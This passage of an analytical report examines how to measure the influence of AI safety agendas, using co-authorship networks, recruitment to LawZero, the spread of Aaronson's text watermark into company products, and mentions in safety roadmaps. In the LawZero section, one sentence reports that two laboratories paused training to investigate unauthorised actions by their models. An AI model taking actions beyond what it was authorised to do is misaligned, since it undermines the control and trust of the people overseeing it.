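Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between authors s and t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum covers every pair that excludes v. For example, three researchers in Berkeley might all have written papers with one another, and three in London might have done the same, with the two groups connected only by a professor who has written with all six. The professor scores 9, because the shortest path between each of the nine Berkeley–London pairs runs through the professor. The other six researchers score 0, regardless of the quality of their papers.

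In the actual network, under 10 per cent of authors had several affiliations across the 200 papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Both figures can be right only if fewer than a sixth of all authors were above that threshold, rather than the usual quarter. This is possible because authors with a single paper typically lie on no shortest path, so they tie at a betweenness of zero. Academics were also over-represented at the top, and the Columbia students took this to suggest that a handful of "superstar" researchers have outsize influence on collaboration.

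A central position in Roytburg and Miller's network does not necessarily reflect the influence of someone's ideas, because a professor can become a bridge simply by supervising people who later work in different places. The study reduces the effect of long author lists by weighting each link by 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors. In a paper with seventeen authors, such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, each link has a quarter of the weight of a link in a two-author paper. But each author gets sixteen links, with a total weight of 4, compared with 1 for a two-author paper, so large collaborations still add more to a person's connections.

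Most authors with several affiliations had moved in mid-career. Only a minority were graduate students who joined companies or non-profits after their first papers, so departing students are not the whole explanation either. Senior people who change sectors may connect the field more than any professor's former students do.

The choice of papers probably favours academics, and perhaps Russell in particular. The Columbia students started from landmark papers and compared their selection with four reading lists, one of them CHAI's. Readers who commented on the study thought 200 papers was too few. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that such training programmes use mentors from universities. A fellow who lists a university as their affiliation makes that university look more central than it is. The students accepted that this could be a problem and plan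 to check it. They also said they chose co-authorship because they were studying the structure of collaboration, not influence.

A bridging position is still useful information about an eminent entrant, because an idea can spread further from someone with links to many institutions. A researcher could check whether this happened with assistance games by comparing how often Russell's direct coauthors took them up before and after first writing with him. Making the same comparison for a less famous academic with a similar score would help separate the effect of position from that of fame.

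### LawZero's hiring and the October appeal

New recruits provide different evidence from former students, because many have already built careers elsewhere. LawZero has been hiring since its launch, and in October 2025 Bengio shared a post describing it as "growing fast" and inviting applications. LawZero launched with over 15 researchers and does not appear to have published a headcount since. Ten authors listed it as an affiliation on a July 2026 paper, which gives a minimum headcount, since not everyone there will have worked on the paper.

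Staff growth partly reflects funding, so it matters more where the recruits come from. A student of Bengio's who moves across Montreal to LawZero adds little evidence of influence. An engineer who leaves a leading AI company to join, or a researcher who drops an established topic for Scientist AI, is stronger evidence because each gave something up. Michael Cohen, a postdoctoral researcher under Russell who co-wrote the 2026 paper, was already working on designs for safe agents. His contribution shows that the agenda appealed to someone from another eminent entrant's group, but not that it changed his direction.

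On 8 October 2026 Bengio tried to recruit such people directly in an open letter in the publication Transformer. He urged "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" to leave frontier AI companies if they put safety first (Bengio, 2026). He said he did not judge those who stayed, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He wrote that LawZero and similar organisations lacked "time, and people like you".

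The appeal could lead people to resign for different reasons, which a count of resignations would not separate. Someone who leaves to campaign for a pause has responded to Bengio's warning. Someone who joins LawZero may believe in Scientist AI or may simply want to work with Bengio. The best evidence of the agenda's influence would be someone leaving and then developing Scientist AI at an organisation Bengio does not run.

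People were also leaving before Bengio wrote his letter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026), which noted earlier resignations over safety at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a separate letter calling for tools to slow AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported in another article. Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Any rise in departures that autumn could be due to these events, and Bengio quoted Coxon in his letter.

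To detect a response, a researcher would need the dates of departures from each company for at least a year before the letter and several months after it, with each person's role and next employer. Bengio's choice of audience suggests comparing his former students with similar colleagues. In an invented example, the share of former students leaving each month rises from 1 to 3 per cent, while the share of colleagues leaving rises from 1 to 2 per cent. The researcher would treat the colleagues' rise as the effect of everything else that happened and attribute the extra percentage point to the letter. That would probably underestimate the letter's effect, because it was addressed to the colleagues as well. With only a few dozen former students, two or three resignations could produce the whole difference by chance.

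LawZero has better data in its weekly applications, with each applicant's current employer. These would show within a month or two whether the letter had an effect, long before people had worked out their notice periods. LawZero could publish the totals without naming anyone. Asking applicants when they first considered leaving would help separate those Bengio persuaded from those who had already decided to go. As of early December 2026, neither LawZero nor the companies appear to have released such figures, and there seems to be no public count of people who left because of the letter.

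## Uptake in AI laboratories

Recruits can introduce an idea to a company, but managers decide whether the company uses it. Those decisions matter a great deal for an AI safety agenda because a handful of companies train the most capable models. The decisions are also hard to observe because these companies choose what to publish.

### Evidence of use, from weak to strong

| Public evidence | What it establishes | What may stay hidden |
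|---|---|---|
| Citation in a company's paper | A researcher there knew of the agenda | Unpublished papers, and ideas used without credit |
| Team or job advertisement | The company is paying for work on the problem | Teams with vague names |
| Experiment | Staff tried the method | Failed trials, and successes that would help a competitor |
| Method in a system card | The company applied it to a particular model | Models kept for internal use, and details useful to attackers |
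| Deployed feature | The method affects what users receive | How the feature works |

A system card is the document in which a company describes a new model's tests and safeguards.

Evidence near the bottom of the table is a stronger sign that a lab uses an idea, but not of where the idea came from. The lab's engineers may have invented a deployed feature themselves, whereas a citation at least shows that someone at the lab had heard of the scientist's work. Crediting an agenda with a product requires evidence that the lab knew of the work, evidence that it uses the idea, and some way of connecting the two.

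### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to find out whether one event led to another when they have a single case and no comparison group. For an idea in a laboratory, it has four steps:

1. Before searching, write down the path by which the idea should have travelled from the scientist to the product, one link at a time.
2. For each link, list the traces it would leave, such as a dated talk or a citation, and judge how likely each is to become public.
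3. Search for the traces, and record the ones that don't turn up as well as the ones that do.
4. Do the same for the rival explanation, that the laboratory reached the idea alone or got it from someone else. Look hardest for traces that only one explanation predicts.

How much a trace matters depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under the other:

odds after = odds before × P(trace | borrowed) / P(trace | not borrowed)

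Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is as likely as not to have borrowed a scientist's idea. It would publicly credit the scientist 40 per cent of the time if it had borrowed the idea, and 4 per cent of the time if it had not. Finding a credit then raises the probability of borrowing from 50 to 91 per cent, and finding none lowers it to 38 per cent. For a more secretive company, the two crediting rates might be 5 and 0.5 per cent. A credit would still raise the probability to 91 per cent, but its absence would lower it only to 49 per cent.

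Multiplying the odds for each new trace is valid only if the traces are independent. Ten news stories that repeat one company's announcement, for example, count as one trace.

### Aaronson's watermark and its rivals

Watermarking is a good test case because Aaronson's scheme has a distinctive formula, which Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, set out in full. For each possible next token v, the model supplies a probability p. A secret key and the last few tokens together determine a number R between 0 and 1 that looks random. The server picks the token with the largest value of

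R^(1/p)

Suppose "rain" has a probability of 0.8 and a random number R of 0.5, while "snow" has a probability of 0.2 and an R of 0.9. Their values are 0.42 and 0.59, so the server writes "snow". Over many keys, the server would still choose "rain" 80 per cent of the time. The detector recomputes R for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − R), which averages 1 per token in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

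Tracing the influence of Aaronson's watermarking scheme means following it from OpenAI, where he devised it in autumn 2022, through his talks to engineers elsewhere, and then to products. The early steps are well documented. He described the idea in his November 2022 lecture, and his August 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* mentions many later talks, including one at Anthropic. A reader replied that they remembered such a talk at Johns Hopkins in "2021? 2022?". The talk can't have been in 2021 if Aaronson's date for devising the scheme is right, which illustrates why dated records are better evidence than memories.

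Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme. He says that by the time he sat down to write one, researchers in the field had already absorbed it and moved on. Researchers cite his talks instead, crediting either him alone or him and Kirchner.

The main rival explanation is that companies learned watermarking from universities. In January 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published their own scheme, in which a key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step. The model favours green words, and a detector counts them. This changes the model's probabilities, while Aaronson's formula preserves them on average, so a later product's mathematics can indicate which scheme it more closely resembles.

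Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (July 2023) introduced another scheme and criticised both earlier ones for systematically biasing the model's output, whereas Sander and colleagues call Aaronson's the earliest "distortion-free" scheme. Both descriptions are defensible because Aaronson's scheme preserves each token's probability on average, but when the same few words recur in a text, the key produces the same numbers again and the choices are no longer independent. Google and Meta later added ways of handling such repeats.

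### The tool OpenAI held back

OpenAI had both the watermark's inventor, Aaronson, and Kirchner's working prototype, but for years it released nothing. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2024, which found that staff had debated the project for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about one. "It’s just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper. Aaronson had said in late 2022 that OpenAI planned to present the work in more detail within months, but The Decoder noted that nothing had followed.

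Aaronson says OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a competitor without one. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one (Willison 2024, quoting the Journal's report), so general hostility to the idea can't have been the reason. In its August 2024 statement, OpenAI instead emphasised a technical weakness. It described the method as highly accurate but less robust when someone translates the whole text or rewords it with another system. The two accounts are compatible, since a company has less reason to risk losing customers over a watermark that cheats can remove.

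In mid-2024, OpenAI had a nearly finished tool, but a count of deployed features would have shown no uptake there. The public knew about the prototype mainly because Aaronson, a visiting academic with a blog, had talked about it. If an ordinary employee had come up with the same idea, the public might not have learned of it until the Journal's investigation.

### Four companies in 2026

By December 2026, four large AI companies had text watermarks with some connection to Aaronson's.

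| Company | Scheme | Connection to Aaronson's scheme | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Similar principle, different way of choosing the token | In Gemini by October 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | The company traces this family of methods to his proposal | Announced in August 2026, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Similar random values and detection score | Announced in October 2026, EU first |
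| Meta | TextSeal, TextSeal2 | Uses his formula | Code released |

Meta is the clearest case. TextSeal applies Aaronson's formula with two keys and flips a coin to choose between them for each token. His original scheme always gives the same answer to a repeated prompt under the same key, and the second key fixes this. TextSeal2 merges the two keys into one. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, its detection rate for 100-token answers is 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's. Sander and colleagues cite Aaronson and Kirchner for the formula, and neither man is among the paper's fourteen authors. Under the citation coding scheme, this counts as "result extended", and the uptake appears to be independent.

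Influence on Google is harder to establish. Google DeepMind described its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The scheme draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and chooses among them in a knockout tournament, where higher pseudorandom scores win. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) classes it as a distortion-free scheme with adjustable strength. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google DeepMind's claim that this was the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark, with millions of users.

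The *Nature* paper cites Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme as an existing method and uses it as a benchmark, while presenting the tournament method as new. DeepMind's researchers knew of his scheme before they published theirs, so the simplest version of independent invention, that they had never heard of it, is ruled out. Aaronson describes SynthID as based on his scheme. He may well be right, but he has an interest in the answer, and using his scheme as a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that DeepMind built on it. A dated design document from before the team had read about his scheme would settle the matter.

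Anthropic gives credit more openly. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) names SynthID-Text as the method and credits Aaronson's 2022 proposal as the origin of this kind of watermark. Anthropic had also hosted one of his talks, but its choice of SynthID suggests that the working method came from Google's paper. There is also good evidence that Anthropic has deployed the watermark. On its help page, it warns that six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a user changes certain sampling settings, which it would be unlikely to know if it only had a plan.

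OpenAI is the most interesting case because Aaronson's idea began there. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) said the company was using Google's SynthID for images and working on measures for text. In October it announced its own text watermark, textGrain, which it said "matched or exceeded" approaches such as SynthID, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

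At each step, textGrain uses a key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random-looking values. It then makes the choice of token depend on the table, but only up to a fixed limit, so that some fresh randomness remains. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the method as a combination of Kirchenbauer's scheme and Aaronson's. The table's values come from the same family of distributions behind Aaronson's formula, and the detector adds up the same kind of score, −log(1 − Y).

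The shared score is weaker evidence of Aaronson's influence than it looks. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee point out that it is Fisher's method of combining test results, which statisticians used long before language models existed. The combination of keyed values with unchanged average probabilities is more distinctive, but several published schemes had it by 2026. OpenAI's engineers could have taken it from Kirchner's prototype, from those papers or from both. They are unlikely to have worked completely independently of Aaronson, who had worked on the problem at the same company. Its designers would have to say how much of textGrain comes from him, and the description of it as a marriage of two schemes comes from academics at the University of Pennsylvania, not from them.

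### The law and the decision to deploy

The design of a watermark and the decision to switch it on can have different causes. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the Act's transparency duties start to apply on 2 August 2026, and the code itself is voluntary. Anthropic says it is watermarking text to comply with the Act, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the company's approach as a response to the Act.

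Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reports that OpenAI would begin by watermarking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. This would be expected if the law drove the decision, whereas leaders persuaded by Aaronson's arguments would have had little reason to confine the watermark to one region. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but only because it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark by region. Google is the exception, since it deployed SynthID-Text almost two years before the legal duty applied.

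Aaronson's proposal probably influenced how companies watermark text more than whether they do. The law would still have required a mark without him, and Aaronson ends his own account by thanking the EU. But companies might then have used something closer to Kirchenbauer's scheme. His work could also have helped convince legislators that marking text was feasible, but showing this would require records of the drafting.

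The deployed watermarks still fall short of what he wanted. He complains that Google heavily restricted who could use its detector. Anthropic has promised a detection service, and OpenAI is starting with access for researchers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but 17 per cent after someone changes a quarter of the words.

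### Assistance games and human feedback

No comparable evidence links assistance games to a product. The method most likely to have come from them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies used to turn raw language models into assistants. People compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the model towards answers that the network scores highly. As in Russell's assistance games, the designer does not have to write the goal down.

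Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the influential paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" in 2017, a year after the first paper on assistance games, so they could have drawn on that work. But the paper describes its algorithm as following the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. It cites Russell for the concern that a machine's objectives may not match human values, which counts only as "noticed" on the ladder of influence. It also cites Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, which predates the agenda.

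The two methods also handle uncertainty about the goal differently. Standard RLHF treats the network's scores as the goal once the network is trained, whereas the machine in an assistance game keeps learning about the goal while it works. *AssistanceZero*, which Russell and Dragan co-wrote, presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. They had more reason than most to claim that RLHF came from their agenda, so their treatment of it as a competitor is strong evidence that it didn't.

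Clarifying questions are a closer match. Suppose an assistant thinks its user probably wants one of two things. The right action gains 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and asking loses 1. If p is the probability of the likelier goal, acting at once gains 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, points on average, and asking first gains 9. The assistant should therefore ask unless p exceeds 95 per cent. If the wrong action would lose 100 points, perhaps because it deletes the user's files, the threshold rises to about 99 per cent.

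A model trained with RLHF may also ask questions more often when the stakes are high because the people rating its answers liked that. An experimenter could vary the stakes and the ambiguity separately and see whether the model's questions follow the thresholds above. A good match would show that the model behaves as if it were playing an assistance game. It would not show how the model came to behave that way, since human assistants who have never read Russell ask such questions too.

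Evidence that a company's method derives from the 2016 paper would have to come from inside the company, such as a training document that cites the paper or an account from the engineer who chose the method. The idea certainly has a route into Google DeepMind through Dragan, who co-wrote the paper. The 2025 *Shallow review* lists her under both assistance games and Google DeepMind, and also under the adjustment of models after their initial training. As of December 2026, no public record appears to show that the idea reached a released model by that route.

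### Experiments at a larger scale

One reason for companies not to pursue assistance games was that nobody could solve large ones. The assistant has to plan its own actions, infer the user's goal and predict how the user will respond, so the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. *AssistanceZero* is the main recent attempt to solve this problem.

In a Minecraft-like world, a person builds a structure with help from an assistant that can place and break blocks but can't see the plan. There are far too many possible plans for the assistant to check one by one. The method extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that mastered board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The extended network also predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn reward. The search can then compare an action that is right under one likely plan with one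 that is acceptable under several.

The assistant did better than assistants trained with standard reinforcement learning or by imitating people. In a study with human participants, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is good evidence that the approach can work beyond toy problems, but the task was easier than a company's would be in two ways. Checking whether a block is in the right place is much easier than scoring the quality of a legal letter. The researchers also needed a reasonable model of how people build, while a company would need a model of how people behave in every kind of conversation.

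The 2026 paper on provably optimal learning algorithms addresses a different obstacle, the resources needed to learn such a game, but only in theory. No frontier company appears to have published an experiment that trains a large language model as the assistant in one of these games.

### Matching by name and by content

Searching company documents for an agenda's name will miss work that uses the idea under another name. None of the four companies named its watermark after Aaronson, and technical papers often call his method "Gumbel-max". A team that built an assistant with an explicit estimate of its user's goals could easily call the work "intent modelling" and never mention Russell.

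Searching by content overcounts influence because it credits a famous agenda with ideas that are older or came from elsewhere. A search for systems that request human input when uncertain would credit Russell with a feature that software had long before 2016. A search for text watermarks would credit Aaronson with Kirchenbauer's. The error grows when a company puts a fashionable label on its existing work, since the project then turns up in searches for the label as well as the content.

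The researcher can limit both errors by writing down in advance what the agenda added to earlier work. Aaronson's scheme added a keyed choice of tokens that preserves their probabilities on average, and assistance games added a human who can choose to teach the machine. Only projects with the added feature count as matches, and each match then needs its own process tracing.

The overlap between the searches can be used to estimate roughly how many uses both missed. Suppose that, after checking, the search by name found 8 real uses and the search by content found 10, with 4 in common. If the searches are independent, the total is about 8 × 10 / 4, or 20. Together they found 14 different uses, so about 6 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both searches miss secret projects.

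### Scientist AI and guaranteed safety

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that a frontier company has tested or used Scientist AI, or has applied a guaranteed-safe method with all three of its parts to a frontier model. Some companies may have done so privately. Given OpenAI's long silence about its watermark, the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that none has.

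Surveys that sort companies' safety papers by topic can narrow the search for uptake. The *Shallow review* lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 12 or 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta, but none for xAI or the Chinese companies. According to the review, most of the industry funds the routine adjustment of models. Under Scientist AI it names only two people, Bengio and Younesse Kaddar. These entries suggest where published effort goes, but they need checking. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, complained that the titles given for its papers were apparently invented, although the links worked.

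Companies use safeguards that resemble Bengio's guardrail. Anthropic, for example, has described classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. But it published that design on 31 January 2025, three weeks before Bengio and colleagues posted the Scientist AI paper. The mechanisms also differ, since the classifiers learn to recognise forbidden content, whereas Bengio's Predictor is meant to estimate the probability that releasing an answer would lead to harm. The date and the mechanism are both evidence against Bengio's influence on the design. If a later version estimated such probabilities, it would be worth checking for his influence.

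LawZero plans to demonstrate its guardrail in 2027. A company that tests the idea privately today has little reason to announce it. Once LawZero has a product to offer, it will want to publicise any well-known customer, so a continued lack of announcements would then be stronger evidence that AI companies had declined to use it.

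## Mentions in safety roadmaps

Companies keep much of their safety research private, but they publish roadmaps, as do governments and groups of experts. A roadmap lists the safety research that its writers think should be done. Including a scientist's agenda may steer students and grant panels towards that agenda. But the mention may show only that the agenda exists, or that the scientist helped to write the roadmap.

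### Six documents

Large groups of experts wrote two of the main roadmaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, came out of a meeting of more than 100people from 13 countries in Singapore that May. It replaces the 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which remains useful for comparison. The other roadmap, the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), summarises for governments the evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and safeguards.

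Two more roadmaps come from companies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists work that outside researchers could start now.

The last two are British. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a research agenda in 2025. The Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI helps to run, has its own list of questions and a call for proposals, which the UK government's grants website lists as *The Alignment Project*.

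### A depth scale

A simple count would treat one reference among hundreds the same as a funded programme. This scale separates them:

| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| Absent | The document does not name the agenda, cite a seed paper or describe the agenda's distinctive idea. |
| Cited | A name or reference appears, but a reader could not learn from it how the agenda works. |
| Described | At least one sentence explains the approach. |
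| Listed as a priority | A shortlist that leaves out other research in the document includes the agenda, or a category in which the agenda is the only example. |
| Given money or a team | The organisation behind the document pays for the work or assigns staff to it. |

The whole 2026 Singapore Consensus is about research priorities, so an agenda counts as a priority here only if it is on the shortlist near the front, which sorts the most urgent directions into seven policy areas. For the International AI Safety Report, the codes cover the chapter on technical safeguards and the mitigations for loss of control, where a technical agenda would belong. The numbers in brackets refer to the sections that support each code.

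| Agenda | Singapore Consensus, June 2025 | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Described (2.1.1) | Absent | Described (2.1) |
| Aaronson's watermark | Topic only (3.2) | Topic only (3.3) | Topic only (4.1) |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Described (2.2.6, 2.3.2) | Described (3.3) | Described (2.3.2) |
| Scientist AI | Described (3.1.3) | Described (2.2.2) | Listed as a priority (shortlist, 3.2) |
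| Hinton's suggestion | Not yet proposed | Absent | Absent |

"Topic only" means that the document discusses watermarks for AI text without naming Aaronson's scheme. The table omits the company and British documents because their summaries do not give enough detail to code them, and nobody appears to have published a coding of the full texts.

Scientist AI has the highest code. In 2025, Song and colleagues listed it as one of two examples of guardrails for AI agents. The 2026 edition describes it in almost the same words, but it is now the only example under that heading, and the shortlist includes "using non-agentic AI systems as safer guardrails for agents".

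The 2025 edition proposed research on training systems that lack agency, which is closer to Bengio's wider aim. The 2026 edition replaces that passage with a recommendation for sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can affect. It therefore prioritises the guardrail rather than the larger programme of building highly capable AI without agency.

Both editions also overstate the evidence. They cite the February 2025 Scientist AI paper for the claim that certain approaches could guarantee the detection of unsafe actions, with quantitative error bounds. That paper has no equations, and nobody can yet calculate the bound in the 2026 safety argument.

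Guaranteed-safe AI became less prominent, although its code stayed the same. In 2025 it had its own section, which covered turning what a network has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from verified parts. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus it shares a short section on verification, which describes current methods as neither common nor practical for frontier systems. Bengio and colleagues were similarly cautious in the International AI Safety Report, writing that proofs of safety assume that test conditions match those in use, and that the methods cannot yet handle large models. A coder should therefore record the length and tone of each passage as well as its level.

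Both Singapore editions contain the same sentence on assistance games, but the 2026 edition adds that it remains unclear how to define a person's true goals when their preferences are incomplete or easily changed. The International AI Safety Report's chapter on safeguards covers reinforcement learning from human feedback at length but does not mention assistance games, the subject of Russell's agenda. The report's bibliography does include a chapter in which Russell warns about the problem of controlling AI.

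The same chapter describes text watermarks as typically "subtle biases in word choices and style". This description fits Kirchenbauer's scheme better than Aaronson's, which leaves each word's probability unchanged on average.

### The authorship problem

Several people who proposed these agendas also helped to write the roadmaps.

| Document | Affiliated people and their roles |
|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | Bengio, Russell and Tegmark (planning committee); Tegmark and Mindermann (writing coordinators); Dalrymple (contributor) |
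| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Bengio (chair); Russell and Hinton (senior advisers); Mindermann (adviser to the chair) |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Bengio, Russell and Tegmark (steering committee); Mindermann (a lead writer) |
| Google DeepMind's plan | Shah, Emmons and Dragan (authors), for assistance games |
| Anthropic's recommendations | None identified |
| AISI alignment team's agenda | None identified |
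| The Alignment Project | Bengio (advisory board) |

Sören Mindermann matters here because he co-wrote the February 2025 Scientist AI paper. Google DeepMind's plan has thirty authors, three of whom are affiliated with Russell's agenda through his centre or the 2016 paper, so a recommendation of assistance games in the plan would not be independent evidence. The plan could still provide independent evidence about Scientist AI, but it appeared within ten weeks of the first Scientist AI paper, so an omission would mean little.

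Removing affiliated documents from the coded table eliminates every mention of assistance games, guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI, including the only "listed as a priority" entry. Aaronson's row appears to remain, but it records only a general interest in watermarks. Hinton's row had no mentions even before the removal. The coded roadmaps therefore provide no independent evidence that anyone ranks these agendas highly.

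That rule may be too strict for documents like these. A group of more than 100 prominent researchers will nearly always include somebody affiliated with any well-known agenda. The contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus include staff from LawZero, Russell's centre and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. One person's comments on a draft are unlikely to determine what the whole document recommends.

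A looser test would count a document as affiliated only if its chair or a lead writer is. Under that test, assistance games would keep "described" in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, although one lead writer, Stephen Casper, has written papers with Hadfield-Menell. Guaranteed-safe AI would also keep its code, but only because the test ignores the other writing coordinators, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute. Scientist AI would still lose "listed as a priority", the highest code in the table, because Mindermann was a lead writer.

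None of this proves that anyone promoted their own work. The strongest hint that someone did is the treatment of guaranteed-safe AI. In the 2025 edition, Tegmark was one of five writing coordinators, Dalrymple was a contributor, and the approach had its own section. In the 2026 edition, Tegmark was only on the steering committee, Dalrymple was no longer listed as a contributor, and the section was gone. But the section could also have disappeared because ARIA had dropped the machine-learning part of its programme on provable safety, or because the 2026 edition reorganised much of its content around recent incidents and AI agents.

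By contrast, the International AI Safety Report's passage on loss of control gives Bengio's approach two sentences and does not use the name "Scientist AI", although he had ultimate responsibility for the report. The writing team had full discretion over the content. As chair, Bengio could presumably have secured more coverage if he had been determined to promote his own agenda.

The roadmaps also draw on one another, so two mentions may be little more evidence of influence than one. The 2025 Singapore Consensus synthesized proposals from the first International AI Safety Report and other lists, including Anthropic's. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report cites the Singapore Consensus. An agenda included in one of these documents has a good chance of appearing in the next, even if nobody has reconsidered its merits.

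### What inclusion is worth

The Singapore documents are meant to include a wide range of views. Song and colleagues tried to accommodate topics suggested by researchers in universities, companies and civil society. The 2026 edition reports a high level of agreement on priorities but notes that not all contributors agree on how to rank them. A researcher who thinks Scientist AI is a poor use of money could still sign such a document, because signing only means accepting that the topic belongs somewhere in it.

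The odds formula from process tracing can show how much weaker a mention is as evidence of use when it comes from an inclusive document. In an invented example, a broad survey mentions 90 per cent of the agendas that independent researchers use and 60 per cent of those they do not. A short priority list mentions 20 per cent and 2 per cent, respectively. Before either document is considered, an agenda has a 50 per cent chance of being in use.

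| | Chance of use if the document includes it | Chance of use if the document omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad survey | 60% | 20% |
| Short priority list | 91% | 45% |

Inclusion in the short list is much better evidence of influence than inclusion in a broad survey, because the short list leaves out so much. Omission from a broad survey is a bad sign, but omission from a short list is only weak evidence because most agendas are missing from it. Hinton's suggestion is missing from a document with more than 100 contributors and from the technical safeguards in a report he advised on.

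The calculation assumes that the list's writers chose what they thought most valuable, which isn't always true. The Alignment Project "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates", so it might omit an agenda because other funders already support it well. Anthropic compiled *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* by asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they considered important, and the list is not comprehensive, according to a copy on the forum GreaterWrong. One enthusiastic employee could presumably get an agenda onto such a list, and an omission might only mean that nobody there wrote an entry.

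The best evidence would be a shortlist published with a list of the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them. None of the six documents appears to have such a list.

### Summaries and commitments

The purpose of a document also limits how high an agenda can score. The International AI Safety Report summarises research and makes no specific policy recommendations. It has more than 1,300 references, and adding another takes almost no effort. Because it neither ranks nor funds agendas, "described" is the highest level any agenda can reach in it. A fair comparison between that code and one from a funder's plan would also show the highest level each document allows.

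A plan requires more commitment than a survey, since staff who work on one problem cannot work on another. UK AISI says that its alignment team will take promising agendas and sketch a safety case for each, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The team will then use the gaps to define smaller problems for specialists in existing fields. If it did this for Scientist AI, it might ask theoretical computer scientists to bound R_shell. Such a request would be far stronger evidence of adoption than a paragraph in a survey, and it would give other researchers a specific problem to solve.

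In practice, many of the Alignment Project's questions involve a different approach. They concern scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems or people supervise stronger AI, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. The project promised to describe other areas in similar detail in later versions. It also invited proposals on topics outside its list and pointed applicants to the lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory.

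People who write summaries have less reason to defend a particular approach than people who write plans. Bengio and colleagues stressed that formal verification proofs fail on large models, which an organisation that had just funded that agenda would be unlikely to do. Summaries are therefore often better evidence of an agenda's scientific standing, while plans are better evidence that someone has adopted it. Plans can also fail, as the cancelled ARIA competition showed, so the top level of the scale requires a payment or a named team as well as a promise.

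### Following a mention forward

If roadmaps influence research, some mentions should lead to new work. A researcher can check this in five steps:

1. Record the date of the mention and the distinctive idea that any later work would have to use.
2. Search the next two years for a new project, grant or team that uses the idea.
3. Discard anything that began, or had secured its funding, before the roadmap appeared.
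4. Separate affiliated from independent work.
5. Look for a sign that the roadmap mattered, such as a grant application that cites it.

The third step matters because roadmaps often describe work that is already under way. LawZero, for example, launched the same month the 2025 Singapore Consensus appeared, so the document can't have caused the launch.

It is too early for final results because the two-year period ends in June 2027 for the first Singapore Consensus, February 2028 for the International AI Safety Report and July 2028 for the second Singapore Consensus. By early December 2026, the main new commitment to Scientist AI was Canadian and German funding for LawZero, an affiliated organisation. The clearest change for guaranteed-safe AI was that ARIA narrowed its programme. No new team or dedicated grant for assistance games appears to have followed either edition of the Singapore Consensus.

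Watermarks show how a forward check can mislead. The 2026 Singapore Consensus identifies standardisation and integration into applications as the largest barriers to tools for tracing AI content. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced text watermarks within three months of its publication. European law is a much better explanation for these announcements than the Consensus, but a simple check would record them as a success.

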